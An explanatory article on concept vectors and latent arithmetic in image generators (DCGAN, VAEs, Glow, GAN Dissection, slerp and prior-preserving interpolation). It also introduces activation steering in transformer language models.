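# Concept vectors and latent arithmetic in image generators, and how they led to activation steering in language models

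## What is a latent space, and what does it mean to add and subtract concepts in it?

A latent space is the set of all lists of numbers that an image generator can turn into pictures. Each list is called a latent vector, and a small change to it usually makes a small change to the picture. In 2015 researchers found that adding and subtracting these vectors could give a generated face a smile or remove its glasses. A vector that changes one recognisable property when added or subtracted is called a concept vector. Researchers later tried the same operation in language models. This is called activation steering, and it involves adding a vector to the numbers a network computes partway through, which can change the tone or subject of the text.

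Much of the early work with images used generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). Both contain a network that turns a latent vector into an image, but they train it differently, which determines how easy it is to edit a real photograph.

### From random numbers to a picture

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a generator that turns 100 numbers into a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The distribution that supplies the inputs is called the prior. DCGAN's prior is uniform, so every value within a range is equally likely. Many other models use a Gaussian (bell curve), which makes values near zero common and large ones rare.

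Before training, such a generator turns random numbers into visual noise. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train it with a second network, the discriminator, which takes in a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs. Training alternates between two steps. The first step feeds the discriminator a batch of photographs and a batch of generated pictures, then adjusts its weights to raise the probability for the photographs and lower it for the generated pictures. The second step passes new latent vectors through both networks and adjusts only the generator's weights, to raise the discriminator's output. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, whose competition makes both improve.

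Written out, with D for the discriminator, G for the generator, x for a photograph and z for a latent vector, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average over many draws. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects nearly every generated image, and the second term then gives the generator almost no signal to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point. They proved that with unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. Real networks have no such guarantee, and one known failure is a generator that turns many different latent vectors into the same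 picture.

Nothing in this procedure assigns a meaning, such as "glasses", to any of the 100 numbers. Training rewards only a plausible picture for each random draw, so any order in the latent space is a by-product. Radford and colleagues found signs of such order when they trained a generator on photographs of bedrooms and moved in small steps between random points in its latent space. Every picture along the way still looked plausibly like a bedroom, and in one sequence a room without a window slowly became a room with a giant one. Sudden jumps would have been more likely if the network had simply memorised photographs.

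### Getting a photograph into the latent space

Editing an image in latent space requires its latent vector. That vector is known if the generator has just made the image, but not if the image is a photograph. A plain GAN can't supply it, because the generator turns vectors into images and the discriminator outputs just the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned a network that predicts the latent vector z from an image x, but only as a possible extension.

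One can still search for the vector. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, describe the usual method: start with some z, generate the picture, measure how far it is from the photograph, adjust z to shrink the gap, and repeat. The search is slow, and it can settle on a poor match because the error has many local minima. One can also train an encoder (a network that maps a picture to a latent vector) after the GAN is finished. This is much faster, but Xia and colleagues note that with faces it sometimes fails to preserve the person's identity. A variant called BiGAN trains the encoder alongside the other two networks, so it doesn't help with a GAN that has already been trained, as *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) points out.

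A VAE has an encoder from the start. In the design of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder takes a photograph and outputs two numbers for each latent coordinate, a mean μ and a spread σ. The program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and forms z = μ + σε. The generator, which in a VAE usually goes by the name of decoder, turns z back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks at once to reduce the sum of two penalties. The first is the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the output matches the original photograph. The second, the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, measures how far the encoder's output strays from the prior, and for each coordinate it equals

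½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which is the Gaussian prior. It rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2 and the spread stays the same. With a mean of 0 and a spread of only 0.1, it is about 1.8, so it also penalizes the encoder for being too precise.

Without the second penalty, which pulls towards the prior, training could place each photograph far from the others in the latent space, and the decoder would not be trained on the points between them. The penalty makes each photograph occupy a small cloud of points and draws the clouds together around the origin, so that they overlap. A point between two photographs then has a fair chance of decoding to a sensible image. Latent arithmetic relies on this, because the sum of a few vectors is almost always a point that no training photograph occupied.

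VAEs have an encoder, but they produced blurry pictures. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, found that a plain VAE trained on faces drew the front of the face sharply and blurred the rest. They blamed the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error, which is large when a picture is shifted slightly to one side, even though a person would barely notice. They combined the VAE with a GAN, using one network as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator, and measured reconstruction error inside the discriminator instead of on pixels. The combined model could encode a photograph and draw a fairly sharp one.

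### King minus man plus woman

Both Radford's group and Larsen's took the idea of arithmetic from work on words. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks on a prediction task. In one version, the network predicts the words around a given word. They kept the list of numbers, or vector, that training produced for each word, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. An earlier paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had reported that if you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word vector is the one for "queen".

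The general form of the puzzle is A : B :: C : ?, or "A is to B as C is to what?", and the proposed answer is the word nearest to

C + B − A

With A = man, B = king and C = woman, this is woman + king − man. Suppose the words have made-up two-dimensional coordinates, with man at (3, 1), king at (6, 3) and woman at (1, 3). Then king − man = (3, 2), and adding that to woman gives (4, 5). No word is exactly at that point, so the last step is to find the closest word.

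| Word | Invented vector | Distance from (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (4.2, 4.9) | 0.2 |
| princess | (2, 5) | 2.0 |
| king | (6, 3) | 2.8 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 3.6 |
| man | (3, 1) | 4.1 |

The sum works here because queen − woman is (3.2, 1.9), almost the same as king − man. The four words therefore form a near-parallelogram, and you can estimate the fourth corner from the other three. If the step from woman to queen pointed in a different direction, the same arithmetic would give the wrong word.

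Mikolov and colleagues compared the angles between vectors instead of the distances, which gives the same answer in this toy case. They also barred the three input words from being the answer, a rule that later critics of word analogies attacked. Their test had 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. The best model got 65.6% right, which is impressive with a vocabulary of up to a million words but far from showing that the arithmetic always works. The mistakes they printed include "copper is to Cu as uranium is to plutonium" and "Microsoft is to Ballmer as Google is to Yahoo." Averaging the difference over ten example pairs instead of using a single pair raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, so a single difference evidently contains a lot that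 is specific to its two words.

When word vectors are added, the result is matched to the nearest existing word, which can hide a fair amount of error. A sum of latent vectors goes straight into the image generator, which produces a picture whether or not the point is a good one. There is also no list of correct answers to check the picture against, so readers of the early image papers mostly had to judge the results by eye.

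### Activations in a language model

Mikolov's method gives each word one fixed vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also starts with fixed vectors but then revises them. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)), where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the layer's computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it can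 have from hundreds of dimensions in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at any point in between are called activations. Adding a vector to the activations means pausing after a chosen layer, adding a list of numbers of the same length to the residual stream, and then running the remaining layers. Because each layer also adds its output to the stream, later layers receive the extra vector in the same form as any layer's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, it stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

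### Concept vectors, coefficients and entanglement

One formula covers a generator's latent space and a language model's activations:

new vector = old vector + α × v

Here v is the concept vector, and the coefficient α sets the strength and sign of the edit. If v stands for smiling, a coefficient of 1 should add a smile, 0.5 should add a fainter one, and −1 should remove a smile. In the word example, v is king − man = (3, 2). Adding it to "woman" led to "queen", and subtracting it from "queen" gives (1.2, 2.9), which is close to "woman".

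It is fairly easy to check whether an edited latent vector still looks like a typical draw from the prior, because the model's designers chose that prior before training. The distribution of a language model's activations isn't chosen in advance, so researchers can only observe which values occur in normal use and guess whether an edited activation is off-distribution, meaning that the model would rarely or never produce it without editing.

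Entanglement means that moving along one concept vector also changes other properties. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional latent space controlled the smile and the second controlled apparent age. Adding the vector (2, 0) would change only the smile. Adding (2, 1) would also make the person look older, and doubling the coefficient to get a broader smile would double the ageing too. The coordinates of a real latent space aren't labelled, so people usually discover entanglement by looking at the generated images.

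Entanglement often comes from the data. Larsen and colleagues computed each concept vector as a difference of means, the average latent vector of faces with a property minus the average of faces without it. They warned that the method has trouble with properties that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their edited faces, being male was correlated with having a mustache, which they attributed to the photographs in the dataset.

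The photographs came from CelebA, which researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released in 2015. The dataset's official page, CUHK MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses", "bangs" and "pale skin". *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022), a survey, ranks it as the most widely used large face dataset in that field. CelebA suits latent arithmetic because each label splits the pictures into the two groups that a difference of means requires. Larsen and colleagues used the labels only after training, to compute the vectors.

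According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a "professional labeling company" supplied CelebA's labels, which range from fairly objective ones like "black hair" to highly subjective ones like "attractive" and "big nose". A concept vector for "attractive" computed from these labels would therefore reflect, at best, the labellers' average opinion of which celebrities are attractive.

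## What did the first experiments with image generators show?

### Arithmetic on generated faces

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether an image generator's latent space had the same kind of structure as Mikolov's word vectors. They searched the web for the names of about 10,000 people, collected three million pictures, and used a face detector to crop out roughly 350,000 usable faces. They then trained DCGAN on these faces, without labels for smiles or glasses.

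Since a plain GAN can't encode photographs, the arithmetic had to start from faces that the generator had drawn. Radford's group picked out generated faces that showed the same thing, such as a smiling woman, and averaged their vectors. They did the same for women and men with neutral expressions. Then they computed

smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

and fed the result to the generator, which drew a smiling man. Another sum, man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses, gave a woman with glasses.

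Each average came from three faces. Results from one face per concept were unstable, but results from three were consistent and matched the arithmetic. Averaging presumably cancels some of what is peculiar to each face, much as averaging ten word pairs had raised Mikolov's accuracy. It also changes the vector's distance from the origin. The group then generated eight more pictures by adding random noise of up to ±0.25 to the resulting vector. These pictures suggest that a small region around that vector decodes to the same kind of face. However, all nine pictures come from the same sum, so they count as one success.

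As a control, they did the same sums on the pixels of the pictures. This gave a noisy overlap of several faces, because the eyes and mouths didn't line up. So the latent space does something that blending pictures can't, but this control is easy to beat. The paper shows a few successful examples and doesn't report a success rate. Trying many sums and counting how often they worked would have been more informative, as would checking that the difference between two arbitrary groups of faces doesn't also produce a smile.

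The same paper describes a "turn" vector, made from four averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right. Adding a growing fraction of it to other faces gradually turned their heads. This is better evidence than the smiling man, because the group applied the vector to randomly drawn faces instead of hand-picked ones. They wrote that it worked "reliably", but again gave no count. Earlier networks could already rotate objects on request, but they had been trained with the angle as an input. DCGAN was trained without any pose information, which the group supplied only afterwards by sorting a few pictures into left and right.

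### Removing windows from bedrooms

A lesser-known experiment in the DCGAN paper changes numbers in the middle of the generator instead of at its input. The generator builds a picture through a series of layers, and each layer computes a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of activations, one for each location in the picture. Radford's group asked whether particular maps were responsible for the windows in the bedrooms their generator drew.

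The researchers generated 150 bedroom images and drew 52 boxes by hand around the windows. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature map a weight, to predict from activations in the second-highest convolutional layer whether a location was on a window. The positive examples were activations inside the boxes, and the negative examples were activations from random places in the same images. The researchers set the 200 feature maps with weights above zero to zero at every location, and generated new bedroom images with and without this change.

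Most of the windows disappeared. Similar-looking objects, such as doors and mirrors, replaced some of them. The rest of the room kept its layout, but the pictures got worse. The paper doesn't compare this with switching off 200 other maps, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is specific to windows. Still, the experiment is closer to activation steering than the face arithmetic is, because it finds a concept in a network's activations and then intervenes there.

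Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, turned this kind of experiment into a measurement. They used a separate network that labels every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. This let them find feature maps that were active wherever the generator drew, say, a tree. Such a map might only accompany trees without causing them, so they also forced sets of maps on and off and computed the average causal effect:

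effect = E[trees with the maps on] − E[trees with the maps off]

Here E is an average over many pictures and locations. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, switching off more of the tree maps removed more of the trees, while the buildings remained. According to a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the generator also filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

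Adding objects was less predictable. Activating the 20 maps most specific to doors could add a door to a building, but rarely to a tree or the sky. The effect of an edit in the middle of a network therefore depends on how later layers process it.

### Editing real photographs

These edits all changed pictures that a generator had produced. Larsen and colleagues could edit photographs, because their model, which combined a VAE and a GAN, could encode a face and reconstruct it fairly sharply.

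In the combined model, each network had its own training objective. The encoder learned from the KL term and the reconstruction error. The decoder learned from the reconstruction error and the discriminator's output, with an adjustable weight between them. The discriminator learned only to tell photographs from generated pictures. It was not trained to reduce the reconstruction error, which compared activations inside the discriminator, because it could have brought that error to zero by computing the same activations for every picture.

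To edit a face, Larsen's group encoded the photograph, added a concept vector computed from the CelebA labels, and decoded the sum. When they added bangs, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the person's own hair, so the same vector produced different bangs on different faces. Some other edits changed more than intended. For example, making a face male also added a mustache. The group called the results "not perfect" and showed them in a grid of example faces, but did not measure how often an edit worked or how well it preserved the person's identity.

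The researchers ran a numerical test on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of about 13,000 photographs with scores for properties such as age and expression. They gave each model a list of properties from a test photograph and had it generate matching faces. A separate network then estimated the properties of those faces, and the researchers compared the estimates with the original list.

| Faces | Cosine similarity, best of 10 (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
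|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 0.9193 | 14.20 |
| VAE/GAN | 0.9114 | 22.39 ± 1.16 |
| VAE | 0.9030 | 27.59 ± 1.42 |
| GAN | 0.8892 | 27.89 ± 3.07 |

The combined model did best, although the cosine scores are close together and count only the best of ten attempts. The test came from *Attribute2Image* (2015), where even a baseline that simply retrieved training photographs with similar properties scored 0.87. (The numbers in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the preprocessing and the estimating network differ.)

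More importantly, for this experiment Larsen's group trained new versions of the models that received the list of properties as an extra input. The table shows how well those models follow labels. It doesn't test latent arithmetic, such as whether adding a "glasses" vector gives a person glasses.

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, came somewhat closer to measuring the latent space itself. They computed a glasses vector from 1,000 random faces with glasses and 1,000 without, and showed glasses gradually appearing as the vector's coefficient rose from 0 to 1. They also trained a linear classifier for each of CelebA's 40 properties, using only the 100 latent numbers of each photograph. The better of their two models averaged 88.7% accuracy, against 79.9% for classifiers that used the last-layer features of a standard object-recognition network.

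So the latent vectors contain a lot of information about these properties, and a flat boundary can separate the vectors of images that have a property from those of images that don't. That is encouraging for latent arithmetic, but reading a property from a vector is easier than changing only that property. High accuracy can also be easy to reach when a property is rare, since a classifier that never labels anyone "bald" will be right about most celebrities.

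### Rotation, where plain addition fails

In these face models, useful arithmetic was a by-product of training for something else. Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, trained for it directly. Their network sees pictures A, B and C and has to draw D, so that A is to B as C is to D. With f for the encoder and g for the decoder, training minimises

‖D − g(f(B) − f(A) + f(C))‖²

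which is the squared difference between the correct picture and the one that the arithmetic produces. The first dataset consisted of small computer-drawn shapes in eight colours, four sizes and 24 rotation angles. Because a program had drawn every shape, the correct answer always existed, and the group could measure errors instead of judging pictures by eye.

They compared plain addition with a model that computes the step from both the difference f(B) − f(A) and f(C), the representation of the picture to be changed. They trained both models on single steps, but in the test they also applied the same change up to four times in a row.

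| Change | Addition, 1 step | Addition, 4 steps | Learned step, 1 step | Learned step, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8.39 | 21.5 | 1.98 | 2.87 |
| Scaling | 5.57 | 14.6 | 3.97 | 11.9 |
| Translation | 5.44 | 7.45 | 3.84 | 4.61 |

These are squared pixel errors, so lower is better. Addition comes fairly close for moving a shape but does badly on rotation, because an object that keeps rotating eventually returns to its starting position, while repeatedly adding the same non-zero vector never leads back to the starting point. The decoder could in principle learn to map far-apart points to the same picture, but Reed's group expected that to make training much harder. The learned step can change direction as the object turns. In a reply to reviewers, published with the NIPS reviews of *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, the group reported that the latent vectors of a rotating shape appeared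 to form a ring.

DCGAN's turn vector did rotate heads, but this is compatible with Reed's result. A face that turns from left to right covers only part of a circle, and a straight line can approximate a short arc. The turn vector is therefore evidence that pose is roughly linear over the range of poses in a collection of portraits, and Reed's result is a reason not to assume the same for full rotation.

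The group then tested video-game characters and 3D models of cars. For the characters, the network had to transfer an animation, such as walking or casting a spell, from one character to another that wasn't in the training data. Plain addition had an average error of 56.0. A model that kept identity and pose in separate parts of the latent vector did about the same, at 56.5, but the error fell to 23.0 when training also used labels for each character's sex, hair, armour and so on. With cars, the learned step could rotate a car that wasn't in the training data, but the pictures deteriorated before the car had turned halfway around. Two of the reviewers complained that the paper compared its models only with each other and not with earlier methods.

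### Editing the features of a classifier

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, dropped the generator altogether. They used VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, which has no means of drawing anything. Their method has four steps:

1. Run photographs with and without a property, such as glasses, through VGG-19 and record the activations at three of its layers.
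2. Subtract the average for the faces without glasses from the average for the faces with them.
3. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations of the photograph to be edited.
4. Search for a picture that produces the new activations, by starting with some picture and repeatedly adjusting its pixels.

The last step replaces the decoder. It is slow, taking about 20 seconds for a 200 by 200 pixel image and five minutes for a 1280 by 960 one, but it works at much higher resolutions than the generators of the time did.

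Upchurch's group also asked people to judge the edits blind, which the earlier face papers had not done. The group made six changes to each of 38 photographs, once with their method, Deep Feature Interpolation, and once with Larsen's VAE/GAN. For each change, 136 online workers chose the version that best showed the new property while keeping the person recognisable. The workers preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall, ranging from 4.6 to 1 for making someone look older to 38 to 1 for glasses.

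The workers' choice reflected both how well each method changed the property and how well it preserved the face, so it doesn't show that classifiers have better concept vectors. The VAE/GAN has to compress the whole face into a short latent vector and redraw it, so it can lose the person's identity before any edit takes place. Deep Feature Interpolation keeps much more detail from the photograph. The group itself observed that the VAE/GAN often produced the right property but failed to preserve the person's identity.

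The method also computes a new "glasses" vector for each photograph, using the 100 most similar faces with glasses and the 100 most similar without. This is easier than finding one direction that works for everybody. In a related task, filling in missing parts of a face, the group used too many similar faces and one result had a nose with two tips, because the average mixed faces looking left with faces looking right. The blind test used only men, since LFW has too few women. All the faces had to be aligned so that their eyes and mouths were in the same places, because without alignment there is no fixed set of activations for "mustache". For the same reason, the method can't rotate an object or change its shape.

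The result matters for the question of where concept vectors come from, because VGG-19 had been trained only to classify objects, yet adding a difference of means to its activations could age a face or open its mouth. In early trials, it did better than a similar network trained specifically on faces. Upchurch's group argued that if such a simple method can edit facial properties, then editing them is too easy a test for generative models.

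### Exact encoding in Glow

Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, removed the encoding problem by building a generator that runs backwards. Glow is a flow, a model in which every step has an exact inverse. A typical step splits the numbers into two halves and leaves one half alone. A small network uses that half to compute a scale s and a shift t, which then change the other half:

y = s × x + t, with the inverse x = (y − t) / s

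If x = 3, s = 2 and t = 1, then y = 7, and (7 − 1) / 2 gives back 3. The model can recompute s and t from the unchanged half, so the small network never has to run in reverse. Many such steps, with the numbers mixed in between, turn a photograph into a latent vector that follows a Gaussian prior, and reversing the steps recovers the photograph.

A VAE changes a face a little just by encoding and decoding it, so some of the differences in an edited picture have nothing to do with the concept vector. In Glow, adding the vector with a coefficient of zero returns the original picture, so any visible change comes from the edit. However, an invertible model like Glow can't compress, so it needs a latent vector of 196,608 numbers for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with DCGAN's 100.

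Kingma and Dhariwal trained Glow on 27,000 high-resolution celebrity faces without using their labels, and kept another 3,000 for validation. They then used the labels to compute a difference of means for properties such as smiling, blond hair and youth. OpenAI's announcement, *Glow* (2018), gives the whole procedure in a few lines of code, with coefficients from −1 to 1. The edited faces are much larger and sharper than those of 2015, but the evidence is again rows of example pictures with the original in the middle. In the paper, Kingma and Dhariwal measured in detail how well the model fits its training data, but they didn't measure the edits.

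The training photographs still limited what an edit could do. *Glow*, an exhibit at the Austrian media-arts centre Ars Electronica, let visitors change a face with a controller. According to the centre, it tended not to give women beards, partly because the training set contained no bearded women.

OpenAI suggested that the same method could change "the pitch of a musical sound" or "the emotion of a text sentence", although Glow itself handled only images. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce their output one piece at a time. Kingma and Dhariwal argued that the hidden layers of such models have no known distribution, which makes it much harder to edit them and still get valid data.

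## How can one move through a latent space without leaving what the model learned?

Blending or adding latent vectors can produce a vector of a kind the generator almost never received in training, and we have little reason to expect a good picture from it. With an image generator, one can check for this before decoding by comparing the vector with the prior.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made this check for straight-line blends, which were common at the time. White wanted techniques for creative uses, such as smooth transitions between pictures. The paper's two principles are to avoid points that are very unlikely under the prior and to expect "dead zones" even among likely points. Model designers often give a latent space more dimensions than the data needs, and training may leave parts of it unused, so even a typical sample from the prior can decode to a poor picture.

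### The middle of a straight line

One can move in a straight line from latent vector a to latent vector b by computing (1 − t)a + tb for values of t from 0 to 1. White objects that the vectors along this line can be too short, meaning too close to the origin. With a Gaussian prior in 100 dimensions, almost every random vector has a length close to 10, but the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7.

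Both numbers follow from the vector's squared length, which is the sum of its squared coordinates. The square of a standard Gaussian coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. For 100 independent coordinates, the squared length therefore has a mean of 100 and a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14.1. The length itself is about √100 = 10. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which is 1/20 at x = 100, so the standard deviation of the length is about 14.1/20, or 0.7.

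At the midpoint, each coordinate is half of one draw plus half of another. Halving a number divides its variance by four, so the variance of each coordinate is ¼ + ¼ = ½ instead of 1. The squared length then averages 50, so the length is about 7.1. That is 2.9 below the usual length, or about four standard deviations. Fewer than one random draw in 100,000 is that short.

This can seem odd, because a Gaussian is densest at the origin. But there is very little volume near the origin in a space with many dimensions, so hardly any draws land there. Nearly all of them land in a thin shell. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, showed that the thickness of this shell stays about the same as the number of dimensions grows. The gap between the shell and the midpoint does grow, so straight lines get worse in larger latent spaces:

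| Dimensions | Typical length | Length at the midpoint | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 400 | 20 | 14.1 | 8 |
| 36,864 | 192 | 136 | 80 |

The last row shows the size of the latent vector in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, when it generates images of 768 by 768 pixels.

DCGAN has a uniform prior, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Points as close to the centre as a midpoint make up a tiny share of this box, even though no point in it is more likely than another. The formulas of Leśniak and colleagues give sampled points a typical length of 5.8, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The midpoint of two samples has a length of 4.1, more than six standard deviations below that.

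### Following an arc

White's remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. It moves along an arc around the origin instead of cutting through the interior:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] b

Here θ is the angle between a and b. If a = (10, 0) and b = (0, 10), then θ is 90° and the straight midpoint is (5, 5), with a length of 7.1. At the slerp midpoint, both weights are sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.707, which gives (7.07, 7.07), with a length of 10. A quarter of the way from a to b, the slerp weights are 0.924 and 0.383, and the length is again 10.

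A right angle is a realistic choice because, in 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so most pairs are between 84° and 96° apart. If a and b differ in length and are at most 90° apart, the vectors along the arc have lengths between those of a and b.

White showed rows of DCGAN pictures with the same endpoints, one row for each method. Pictures near the middle of a row were weak when the path was a straight line, but not when it was an arc. As with the first face arithmetic, these were only examples, with no count of how often each method gave weak pictures.

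### J-diagrams and MINE grids

White also proposed two ways of displaying a latent space. A J-diagram shows an analogy as a grid of pictures. Three corners hold photographs A, B and C, each next to the model's reconstruction of it. The fourth corner shows the picture decoded from B + C − A, and slerp produces the rest. The grid makes it clear that "A is to B as C is to what?" has the same answer as "A is to C as B is to what?", because swapping B and C doesn't change the sum.

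A given model always produces the same diagram from the same three photographs. This makes the diagram useful for comparing two models, or two stages of training, on identical inputs. White used the first three images of the validation set, so nobody could have picked them for their good results. Few early demonstrations had a safeguard like this.

White designed the MINE grid (manifold interpolated neighbor embedding) to deal with the dead zones. He encoded about 30,000 CelebA photographs that the model had not trained on and stored their latent vectors. To explore the area around one face, the method finds its nearest neighbours among the stored vectors, arranges them in a two-dimensional grid and interpolates between them. This keeps the path near the encodings of real faces, but it requires an encoder and many photographs left out of training.

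### The same calculation for latent arithmetic

White applied the argument about length to interpolation, but it also applies to sums such as "smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man". The calculation below is an inference from that argument, and Radford's group didn't test it. However, *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) lists analogies of this form among the operations that don't preserve the prior.

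For independent vectors, the squared length of a weighted sum is the typical squared length times the sum of the squared weights. The midpoint of two vectors has weights of ½ and ½, so its squared length is half the typical value. A − B + C has weights of 1, −1 and 1, so if A, B and C are single random vectors, its squared length is three times the typical value and its length is √3, or about 1.7, times the typical length. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian case, this is 17.3 instead of 10, about ten standard deviations too long.

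If A, B and C are each averages of three vectors, the sum contains nine vectors with weights of ⅓ or −⅓. The squares of these weights, 1/9 each, add up to 1, so the result has the normal length. With DCGAN's uniform prior, the sum of single vectors would also put about a third of the coordinates outside the range from −1 to 1, where the generator was never trained. Using averages of three reduces this to about one in twelve.

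This difference in length may help explain why Radford's group got unstable results from single faces and consistent ones from averages of three. Leśniak and colleagues found that DCGAN produced unrealistic, oversaturated pictures from vectors that were much too long, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual faces, and both could be true. One could test the first by dividing the single-face sum by √3 before decoding it, which would correct its length without averaging. If the pictures remained unstable, length would not be the cause.

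The calculation treats the vectors as independent, which is only roughly right. The vectors for three smiling women share whatever makes the generator draw a smiling woman, and averaging doesn't shrink that shared part. The fourth corner of White's J-diagrams combines three single photographs, so it would be too far from the origin unless their encodings are shorter than random draws or have a lot in common.

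Averaging more faces isn't always better for this kind of sum. With 100 faces in each group, the random part of the result would have a length of only 1.7. Editing one particular face avoids this shrinkage because that face keeps a weight of 1. Hou's glasses vector, computed from 1,000 faces with glasses and 1,000 without, adds only 0.002 to the sum of squared weights at full strength, so nearly all of the change in length comes from the real difference between the groups and the coefficient.

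### How much does the wrong length matter?

Agustsson's group measured the damage caused by blending vectors and proposed a correction based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For a Gaussian prior, the correction divides the blended vector by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A midpoint has two weights of 0.5, so a midpoint of length 7.1 is divided by 0.707, which restores its length to 10.

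A uniform prior needs a separate adjustment for each coordinate. If the prior runs from −1 to 1, the midpoint of two draws is more likely to be near 0 than near 1. A coordinate of 0.5 is larger than 87.5% of these midpoints, so the correction replaces it with 0.75, which is larger than 87.5% of uniform draws. Unlike slerp, this correction restores the prior exactly if the original vectors are independent draws from it.

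To compare the methods, the researchers generated 50,000 pictures with each and computed the Inception score, which is higher when an image classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes.

| Training pictures | Random draws | Straight midpoint | Slerp midpoint | Corrected midpoint | Straight average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.90 | 7.12 | 7.89 | 7.89 | 5.84 |
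| Icons | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 3.45 |
| Bedrooms | 3.90 | 3.57 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.95 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.46 |

Using the straight midpoint between two vectors lowered the score by 4% to 17%. Averaging four vectors, which halves the typical length, lowered it by 7% to 29%. Slerp and the exact correction scored almost the same, so slerp's theoretical imperfection made no visible difference for these models.

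The score for faces fell by 17%, yet Agustsson's group saw little difference between the methods' faces when they compared them side by side. Part of the fall may reflect less variety rather than worse pictures, since the score measures both. Leśniak and colleagues did find that vectors shorter than normal gave sensible but less diverse faces.

The group also took random walks, adding a small random vector at each step. With their step size of 0.5, each step adds a quarter of the normal squared length, so after 12 steps a vector is typically twice its normal length. The uncorrected walks ended in unrecognisable bedrooms and icons. The faces also got clearly worse, although midpoints between faces had looked fine.

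### Can straight lines be saved?

White mentioned plans to construct a special prior for which straight lines would work. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) did something like this in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*. They objected that slerp's paths are longer than necessary and can pass through pictures that have little to do with either endpoint. The path is also unstable between nearly opposite vectors, because a tiny change in one can send the arc around another side of the sphere. Their third objection was that slerp gives up simple vector arithmetic, because the steps along an arc keep changing direction. Every step along a straight line adds the same vector, which one can then add to another face.

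Their alternative keeps straight-line interpolation but changes the prior. It draws a random direction and, separately, a random length, and it produces many more short vectors than a Gaussian would. In one version, the length is distributed like the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, regardless of the number of dimensions. The generator therefore also trains on points near the origin. According to the group's calculation, the mismatch between midpoints and the prior no longer grows with the number of dimensions.

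In tests with faces, straight lines under a normal prior gave "garbage" in the middle, where the discriminator's output fell sharply. Under the new prior, the transitions were smooth. Arcs under the normal prior gave realistic faces, but they often didn't resemble a blend of the endpoints.

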